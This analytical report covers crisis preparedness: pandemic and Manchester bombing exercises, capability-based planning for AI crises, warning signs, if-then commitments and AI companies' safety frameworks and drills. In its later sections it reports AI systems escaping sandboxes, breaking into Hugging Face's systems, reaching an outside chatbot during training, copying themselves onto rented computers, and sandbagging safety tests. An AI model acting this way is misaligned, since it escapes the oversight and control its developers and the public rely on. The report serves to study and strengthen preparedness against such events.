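Hallett's first criticism is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. This failure is separate from the unfinished work on care homes, because even if officials had completed all 22 lessons of Cygnus, Britain would still have had no system for mass testing, contact tracing and isolation. Hallett singles out the lack of attention to such a system as especially damaging.

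The planners neglected contact tracing because it achieves little against influenza. Someone who catches influenza typically passes it on within about three days, whereas the original form of Covid-19 took about five. If officials need four days to test a patient and reach the people she has met, many of those people will already have infected others with influenza, but with the coronavirus there is still about a day to isolate them. In their 2011 strategy, the planners therefore assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading and concentrated on treating the sick, but Britain's large stockpile of influenza drugs was useless against the new virus.

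Both exercises also started well into their simulated pandemics, Cygnus in the seventh week and Crimson Contagion 47 days in. Players could practise dealing with full hospitals, but not finding the first cases or deciding whether to close a border. In February 2020 the first American test kits proved faulty, and for weeks officials could not tell where the virus was spreading, a problem neither exercise would have given them practice at handling.

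In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held a small tabletop exercise on MERS, a coronavirus disease related to COVID-19, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. The exercise had little effect on national plans, which suggests that adding a scenario is not enough if the budget and strategy are still based on a different one. South Korea changed its laws and testing system after a real MERS outbreak in 2015, and in 2020 it was testing and tracing on a large scale within weeks.

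The wrong variant was only part of the problem. Hallett concludes that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, and its hospitals ran close to capacity even in normal times. A severe influenza pandemic might have gone just as badly. American planners had the same weakness. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts had warned for decades about poor planning and a failure to adapt earlier responses to new threats. The report came from the committee's Democratic majority and is highly critical of a Republican administration, but the warnings it describes span presidencies of both parties.

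Official scenario sets often favour familiar dangers, and no organisation can rehearse every variant, but it can find out which of its preparations work only against a particular one. The payments company might practise its response to an attack through a software flaw, then repeat the exercise with a bribed engineer instead. The repair team would not help the second time, and neither would the authority to disconnect if the engineer held it.

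### Two sets of exercises before the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at Manchester Arena. Greater Manchester's hospitals had practised for such an attack that March, and its police, fire and ambulance services had done so in 2016. The two sets of exercises had very different effects.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, studied the hospitals. On 22 March 2017, 108 people, mainly commanders, talked through Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates followed a week later and ran in real time. Ambulance staff divided 187 imaginary casualties among the hospitals, whose staff practised sorting them and planning their care. Both exercises used a new draft plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. The bombing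 happened 54 days after Socrates.

Later that year 86 health workers answered an online survey, 79 of them about Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in an exercise beforehand and 50 had not. Skryabina and colleagues compared the two groups on 18 questions about the response and found a significant difference on only one.

| Average rating | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| My own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
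| My own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| My organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| My organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |

The difference on training is probably real, even among 18 comparisons, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests. But it shows little, because people who had recently attended a training event felt better trained yet rated their performance on the night about the same as everyone else did.

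The survey could have missed a benefit. Staff who had not practised worked beside colleagues who had, and some told the researchers they were glad of it. If the exercises helped both groups, comparing them would hide the effect. A comparison with hospitals in another city would avoid this, but only if a similar attack had happened there.

Interviews with 21 of the Manchester staff give a clearer idea of how the exercises helped. Ambulance controllers did not have to telephone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the plan already set the numbers. One interviewee thought nobody would have dared use a draft plan that night without the results of Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and did so. Staff had also fixed some simple problems with the supply of blood.

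Asked directly, 24 of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Hands-on practice may therefore have been more useful than discussion. However, eight people attended both, and most respondents did operational work, for which Socrates was better suited than an exercise for commanders.

The survey and the interviews both rely on what people remembered and were willing to say months later, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence". Three of the five researchers had worked for the department that provided the exercises, although not on the teams that delivered them. The best support for the researchers' view comes from the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), which criticised almost everyone but accepted that the draft plan for sharing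 out patients had worked well.

The inquiry was still concerned about how long patients had waited to reach a hospital. In the first 44 minutes only one paramedic was in the foyer where the bomb had exploded, and only three went in at all. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters, who had suitable stretchers, took more than two hours to arrive. The services' joint training required their commanders to meet in one place and share what they knew about the danger, but they did neither. The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better.

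Some of this had already happened in May 2016, when the services rehearsed an attack on a Manchester shopping centre in an exercise called Winchester Accord. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. The police force's duty officer, who takes initial command in an emergency, had too much to do. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) reports that an official inspector also warned a senior officer that year that the duty officer would be overburdened in a real attack.

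On the night of the bombing, the duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, was struggling within 26 minutes. He declared Operation Plato, the response to a roaming gunman, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services. Saunders believed that Sexton forgot because he was overloaded. Sexton told the inquiry that he withheld the declaration on purpose because he feared the other services would refuse to send people in. If his account is right, a lighter workload would not have prevented this failure. However, Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

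The hospitals' problems were easier to fix. Staff who found a fault in the blood supply could fix it themselves, within their own building. Reducing the duty officer's workload meant giving some of his tasks to other people and rewriting plans, and the police force had three conflicting plans for Operation Plato. The hospital exercises were also much more recent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fresh memories from that of easier fixes.

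Exercises can reveal some shortages that they cannot fix. Only seven of the ambulance service's 319 available vehicles could set off immediately, according to HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity*. The inquiry's experts thought that the same would happen almost anywhere in the country. Having more vehicles ready would require a larger budget or a different way of using the fleet.

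### When rehearsal helps

Researchers know much more about how people feel after an exercise than about how they perform in an emergency. Skryabina and colleagues found growing evidence that participants know plans and roles better after an exercise, but only a few studies of real incidents, most of them descriptive. In another paper, Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt point out that organisers lack reliable, validated tools for evaluating health exercises. Studies often measure participants' confidence instead, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the forecasting experiments.

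The Manchester interviews suggest that people remember their roles and one another from exercises. One responder arrived at the hospital, recognised colleagues from Exercise Socrates, and felt that they had all done this before. This kind of knowledge depends little on the type of disaster. A nurse who knows who runs the blood bank can use that after a train crash as well as a bombing.

The benefit of an exercise probably fades, though nobody has measured how fast. One member of staff panicked for a few minutes, found the card listing the actions for the role, and then worked "like clockwork", but wasn't sure that this would have happened six months after the training. English health service standards require a discussion exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. An emergency at a random time will therefore come, on average, 18 months after the last live exercise, when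 some participants will have left. Staff will still be able to use the card if someone has kept it up to date.

Recommendations that need money or another organisation's consent have a much worse record. *Manchester*, from the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh, cites Kevin Pollock's review of British emergencies since 1986, which was published four years before the Manchester bombing. Pollock found that the same lessons kept recurring because policy and practice did not change enough. American organisers have no standard way to write up an exercise, and according to the National Academies, worries about legal liability and political reactions discourage them from being frank.

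To make such findings harder to ignore, Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government would have to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on regular preparedness reports as closed, but not those on holding exercises and publishing their lessons.

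If the Cygnus findings had been published, English councils would have learned what the exercise revealed about care homes, but publication would not have funded more staff there. A six-month deadline is also too slow for some emergencies. Manchester's hospitals had less than two months between Socrates and the bombing, and the repairs that helped were the ones staff made without waiting for a report. The payments company could do the same by inviting a manager who can approve spending to its exercise. If the engineers discover that only one person can disconnect the network, the manager can authorise a second person that day.

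## Turning scenarios into capabilities, warning signs and triggers

When a manager authorises a second person to disconnect the network, the payments company gains a capability it can use in a crisis. Most scenario work ends earlier, with descriptions of possible futures, and leaves someone else to work out who would act in each one and what powers or equipment they would need. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this is why AI scenarios are underused. One of their examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it make the cloud provider switch the computers off, even if they don't know how likely the scenario is.

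Writing a scenario in detail can expose a missing capability. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its members realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario. This identified both a capability and a date by which work on it would have to start.

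The group thinks perhaps the biggest risk of this approach is anchoring too much on one story. Brookings (2020) also warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to cling to an initial estimate. A list of capabilities based on one future will omit those that only other futures require.

### Ranking dangers or preparing for many futures

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact to decide what to prepare for. This makes sense for river floods, which have a long record. For AI, the likelihoods are often guesses, and the ranking rules can exclude the dangers that matter most. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

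Organisations can instead look for measures that work acceptably in many futures. The US military adopted capability-based planning for this purpose in the early 2000s. In robust decision making, a related method from RAND, planners test a plan against many futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise the plan.

The two approaches can lead to different decisions. At a 20% chance of a grave attack, the payments company's one-day repair team was not worth its 2.5 million, even though it would prevent a loss of 10 million if the attack came. A planner who cares about robustness might still hire the team, because that choice has the smaller worst regret. If the company hires the team and no attack comes, it has wasted 2.5 million. If it keeps monthly repairs and an attack does come, it is 7.5 million worse off than with the team.

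The better answer depends on how much the managers trust their 20% estimate. If reasonable estimates run from 5% to 50%, there is a good case for the team. But the regrets would be the same if the chance were one in a thousand, so a planner who ignores likelihood will spend money guarding against almost anything.

### From scenarios to a matrix

Mengesha and colleagues designed a procedure for governments that want to prepare for AI crises. It covers four classes of threat: people losing control of AI systems, people using AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three axes with two values each. The cyber axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions. They looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations,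 choosing the most severe if they found several. The matrix they describe has 28 of the 32 possible scenarios.

They fixed the axes in advance because an unplanned collection of scenarios can distort the planning that follows. The US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. If planners count how many of those scenarios call for each capability, one that is useful only against terrorism can score 80%, while one that is useful only in the other disasters can score no more than 20%, even if those disasters are far more common. Fixed axes let outsiders see and challenge the planners' choices, but they don't remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the axes and the preference for severe scenarios is also a bias.

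A capability in this method is a function paired with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off an AI model that people are already using. The researchers listed 65 such pairs. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time?
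- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

The rater also scores effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) and externalities, meaning the harm done by the government's own action, from 1 (low) to 3 (severe). To judge whether a government could improvise something in time, the rater steps through the scenario to the last moment before delay would make the action less effective or more harmful.

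The matrix below is an invented example for a finance ministry. It uses only two of the cyber axes, intent and concentration, which give four scenarios. Each cell shows effectiveness, then externalities, and "N" marks a capability with no substitute.

| Capability | Many gangs attack banks | One state attacks banks | Many banks' AI agents install a faulty repair | One developer's AI agent escapes from a test |
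|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise × agencies (put one in charge) | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1, N |
| Contain × deployment (cut off a model) | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2, N | 3 / 2, N |
| Restore × payments (rebuild the clearing system) | 3 / 1, N | 2 / 1, N | 2 / 1 | not applicable |

Cutting off access to a model does little against gangs running a downloaded copy on their own machines. If all the banks' agents depended on the same online model, cutting it off would stop the faulty repairs, but other customers would lose service too.

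The ministry then chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes.

| Decision rule | Mobilise | Contain | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regret (effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Decisive only (effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Do no harm (effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| No substitute (necessary, effectiveness at least 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

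A cautious ministry would start by naming a lead agency. A ministry that wanted to be able to stop a crisis outright would prepare to cut off models, which the do-no-harm rule excludes. A single average score would have hidden this difference. Mengesha and colleagues use these four rules and add a worst-case rule that counts only existential scenarios.

### What the pilot found

The researchers tested their method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, with no more than two ratings per capability. They present the results as an illustration, and the results are not a sound basis for a budget.

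Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models passed in 32%, the highest share. The researchers suggest that if rankings stay similar under most rules, a government could begin work before settling its attitude to risk.

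Some of that agreement is built into the rules, because anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario must also pass the no-regret rule there. Broadly worded capabilities also have an advantage, because it is hard to think of a crisis in which mobilising institutions would not help at all. Even so, the practical advice is sensible and inexpensive. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Naming a lead institution could have helped the participants in Crimson Contagion, who did not know which federal agency was in charge.

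All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and narrowest for cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, and the researchers conclude that any one gap would defeat the response. Yes-or-no ratings don't support so strong a conclusion, because a response with a gap can still partly succeed, as it did after Katrina, when crews without enough buses still rescued thousands of people from the floodwater.

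To fill in the whole matrix, several experts would have to judge 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28), each on up to five criteria. The researchers tried using language models as raters, but say such ratings must be checked against experts' judgement before they are used. The method also doesn't measure what a particular government can already do, or specify when that government should start building capabilities it lacks.

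### Whether there is time to respond

Deciding when to start is a matter of comparing two lengths of time. An organisation is ready for a capability jump if

lead time ≤ warning time + time before serious harm.

Lead time is how long the organisation needs to decide on a response capability and make it usable. Warning time runs from when it notices a signpost until the jump, and the time before serious harm starts at the jump. This simplification assumes that harm arrives all at once and that the response works.

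Suppose the payments company gets 70 days' warning before attackers obtain a much better tool, and attackers then take another 30 days to do serious damage. The company has 100 days in total. Its lead time is the time it needs to decide plus the time it needs to build.

| Response capability | Deciding without rehearsal | Deciding after rehearsal | Building | Lead time without rehearsal | Lead time after rehearsal |
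|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to disconnect exposed systems | 60 days | 1 day | 2 days | 62 days | 3 days |
| One-day repair team | 60 days | 5 days | 90 days | 150 days | 95 days |
| Second clearing system | 60 days | 5 days | 400 days | 460 days | 405 days |

With 100 days, the company can set up the power to disconnect whether or not it has rehearsed. The repair team is ready in time if the company has rehearsed and 50 days late if it hasn't. The second clearing system is far too late either way. If the warning shrinks to 10 days, leaving 40 in all, only the power to disconnect is ready in time, and only if the company has rehearsed.

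Rehearsal mainly shortens the time it takes to make decisions. People can settle in advance who is in charge, how much they may spend and what evidence will be enough to act, and a board that has already argued about the repair team can approve it quickly later. This is an inference rather than a measured effect, but it fits what happened in earlier emergencies. Britain had a pandemic bill ready for Covid-19 after Exercise Cygnus, but the United States still didn't have enough mask factories after its Crimson Contagion exercise. An exercise can also save some time in building a capability by exposing a missing contract or a faulty step, but engineers still take months to hire and train.

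If building alone takes longer than the time available, the company has to start before any warning comes, but it doesn't always have to build the full capability in advance. A standby contract with a security firm might cut the time needed to build the repair team from 90 days to 30. Adding five days for the decision would give a lead time of 35 days, which is short enough even in the 40-day case. The company would pay a retainer instead of a full team's salaries.

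### Choosing signposts

The condition also helps in choosing signposts. The rehearsed repair team takes 95 days, and attackers take 30 days to do serious damage once they have the tool, so the company needs a signpost that appears at least 65 days before attackers get it. A test in which a freely downloadable model writes a working attack within a day would come too late, because attackers can download the model too. The same result from the best closed model would be more useful if downloadable models take at least 65 days to catch up.

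Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These indicators could give early notice of a general acceleration in AI progress, but the payments company could not use them to predict which attack to expect.

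Regulators have often relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations present systemic risk, and an American executive order set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and for a time the size of a training run was a fair guide to a model's capability.

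Training compute has become a weak warning sign on its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms. If these cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss later models that are just as capable. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of this progress.

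Compute still carries some information. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as final training runs. A company's total computing power may therefore indicate its pace better than the size of any one run.

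Kaplan was mainly responding to another proposed measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of its training. It falls when algorithms improve, even if compute does not grow, and developers can measure it early. But it misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning, when they practise tasks and receive rewards.

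A lower loss does not always mean a more capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit based on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

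Tests of finished models come closer to measuring what matters, but leave less time to respond. Kaplan reasonably proposes using loss as an early warning, alongside these later tests and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

Extrapolating from past test scores doesn't guarantee more warning. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's index in February 2026, when scores had been rising by nearly 16 points a year. A planner with a signpost at 160 would have expected scores to reach it in a little over five months. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161 just two months after Opus 4.6.

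### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take particular measures if a model reaches a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer promising stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The developer doesn't have to predict when this will happen. Deciding in advance also shortens the same part of the lead time as rehearsal does.

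The safeguards still take time to build, so the threshold has to be lower than the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer could measure danger on the capabilities index and needed 90 days to install its safeguards. If scores rose 16 points a year, a margin of four points would be enough. At the pace between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, about eight points in two months, the margin would have to be 12 points, so a threshold set for the slower pace could become too high within a few months.

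Late measurement reduces the margin further. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report for August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. The capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR. If a developer needs a month to establish that a model has crossed a threshold, it loses a month of warning time.

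There is also no universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that some companies define a threshold by what a model can do and others by how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. The paper suggests translating cyber thresholds into expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each successful attack.

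For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs 50,000. The expected annual harm is 1 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to 3 million, so the model adds 2 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how widely the company releases the model. If restricting it to trusted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, or 400,000, the model would cross a threshold of 1 million only if the company released it publicly.

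The calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree, but does not settle the disagreement. A company that wants to release its model can argue that the success rate will be 3%, and outsiders may be unable to check this because companies often rely on private tests. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a figure for biological risk.

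Competition may lead developers to abandon even a clear threshold. A developer that delays a model bears the losses from waiting, while the public gets most of the benefit, and a rival may release something just as dangerous in the meantime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that one company's weak threshold puts pressure on the others to match it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most companies' policies use discretionary wording about pauses, such as "may consider", and several make safeguards depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That concern is fair, but the public gets little protection from a promise that lapses whenever a rival is less careful.

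Pachocki proposes that developers jointly agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Each company would give up less by keeping its promise, provided it could check that the others were keeping theirs. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to check and enforce such commitments, and governments would need their own capabilities to do so.

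The payments company has an easier task because its repair team protects the company that pays for it. Its board can instruct the finance director now to release the money as soon as the signpost appears, unless the board votes to stop the release. If the board has to approve the money again, the company will lose much of the time that rehearsal saved.

### Using forecasts to set priorities

Capability-based planning still needs forecasts to set priorities, since no organisation can build every capability on its list. Mengesha and colleagues leave their scenarios unweighted, which amounts to judging them all equally important. The Centre for Future Generations recommends pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

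In the finance ministry's matrix, cutting off models was decisive in two scenarios and restoring payments in one, so the decisive-only rule favoured cutting off models. Suppose forecasters now estimate that a serious incident, if one occurs, has a 50% chance of being caused by gangs, 10% by a state, 30% by a faulty repair and 10% by an escaped AI agent. Restoring payments would then have a 50% chance of being decisive and cutting off models 40%, so restoring payments would rank first.

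The new order is fragile. If the forecasters moved six percentage points of probability from the gangs scenario to the faulty repair scenario, cutting off models would lead again, by 46% to 44%. Forecasters can easily be wrong by that much, so the ministry should also consider other factors, such as which capability takes longer to build. Naming a lead agency was useful in all four scenarios, so it remains a good idea whatever their probabilities.

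Forecasts are most useful when they bear on a choice. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how an outcome would change under different policies. The payments company would learn more by asking "How likely is a grave attack within two years?" twice, once assuming that it keeps monthly repairs and once assuming that it hires the team, than by asking it with neither assumption. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the team would reduce the risk. A forecast of how soon downloadable models will match the best closed ones would also help the company estimate its warning time.

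The forecasters should work separately from the scenario writers and make their probabilities add up to 100%, to avoid the inflated estimates that Tetlock's experts gave. Planners should not delete a scenario just because its probability is low. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. The finance ministry can give the escaped-agent scenario the lowest priority in its budget and still spend an afternoon finding out who would have the legal power to shut the agent down.

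## Scenarios and drills in AI companies' safety frameworks

If an escaped agent is still running on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down without waiting for a ministry to establish its legal powers. In the first hours of a crisis, AI companies' preparations may therefore matter more than any government's. Several of the largest companies describe these preparations in a safety framework, a published policy for assessing dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Outsiders can seldom check whether the companies have done what they promised.

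### From threat models to safeguards

Safety frameworks use scenarios mainly as threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI writes them for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

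OpenAI derives two thresholds from each threat model. An AI model at "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger. In the cyber threat model, for example, a shortage of skill and labour limits how many attacks criminals can carry out. A High model removes that limit by automating whole attacks, which is the danger the payments company fears. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use it, or offer its strongest abilities only to trusted customers. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal ruling, which gives it more lead time.

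Threat modelling is narrower than scenario planning because it covers different routes to harm but leaves the rest of the world largely unchanged. An executive who had studied all of OpenAI's threat models would still not have considered what to do if two dangers emerged in the same week, or if investors were pressing for a launch.

OpenAI does plan for one outside event, the release of a High or Critical model by a rival without comparable safeguards. Many people in the industry expect this to happen. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards, but it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions.

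OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure. That is reasonable, since nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold without a test for it. But this puts some serious dangers on a second list, for which the company promises research instead of thresholds. These include a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards and "sandbagging", which means performing worse in a safety test than in real use.

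OpenAI still foresaw where one of these dangers could lead, noting in April 2025 that a model able to get around sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could leave the company unable to track all its other risks. Fifteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Despite its earlier warning, OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools, as it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

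### Safety drills at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, gave drills a larger role. The company planned safety drills for fast-moving emergencies, which would build "muscle memory" and test how the organisation held up against the pressures of its own business and culture. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company committee, would call for the drills, and the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, would manage them.

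OpenAI wrote in its public summary, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, that the team "will conduct regular safety drills". The policy itself only recommended holding at least one a year.

An engineer may know that the company should hold back a dangerous model and still hesitate to say so two days before a launch. A realistic exercise might reveal that hesitation, which tests of the model cannot do.

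The beta also created a fast track for emergencies. The Preparedness team could ask the advisory group to deal with a report urgently, while the group's chair worked with the company's leaders on an immediate response. The chief executive or their delegate would make the final decision and could act without the group, though the board could overrule them. This is quick, but it depends on reaching one person and on that person's judgement. thezvi wanted several groups to have a "big red button" to halt work immediately in an emergency.

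OpenAI's safety framework included two worked examples. In the second, staff discover a much better way of prompting models and forecast that a model in training will reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. They use the fast-track process. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board does not object, and an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work.

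The example anticipated the danger but not the pace. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when a model called Astra approached the same threshold in August 2026, the company concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical capability. Everyone in the example also agrees and everything works, so reading it does not prepare people for the pressures the drills were supposed to test. A harder version would give participants three days, a chief executive who doubts the evidence, and no auditor available that month.

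In version 2, OpenAI kept the fast track but decided to "deprioritize safety drills". It said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which people or AI models attack the company's safeguards to find weaknesses. This has some merit, because a company that releases new models every few months can learn more from constant testing than from one exercise a year.

Red-teaming can test whether a sandbox will contain a model, while a drill can show who notices if the sandbox fails, whom they call, and whether that person will stop a training run on which the company has already spent heavily. OpenAI needed both kinds of test because no sandbox is certain to work.

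In May 2026 OpenAI added a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document refers to risk scenarios and an "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", which covers how staff detect an incident, judge its severity, investigate, contain the harm and report to the authorities. The company may hold a review afterwards "if needed". The document does not mention drills. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

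| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | recommended at least once a year | lower priority | not mentioned |
| Emergencies | fast track to the advisory group | fast track to the advisory group | incident response plan |
| Model at the highest level | no further development unless safeguards reduce the risk to "high" | halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | no release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |

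OpenAI does not seem to have published an account of any drill it held under the beta. In October 2026, however, a spokesperson said that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). These sound like tabletop exercises. The statement included no dates, participants or results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises changed anything.

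It is also unclear how much remains of the team that was to manage the drills. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists.

A real incident is better evidence of readiness than the spokesperson's statement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current safeguards and its approach to incidents. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the response times. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

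The company also has a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs. But someone must first decide to give the order. In August OpenAI had set a rule for its most serious alerts: staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert belonged to that class, staff took about five times the 30-minute limit. An unannounced drill could show whether the people on call have become faster since.

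### What version 2 requires at Critical

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while development continues, so OpenAI should put these protections in place before it resumes, rather than only specify them.

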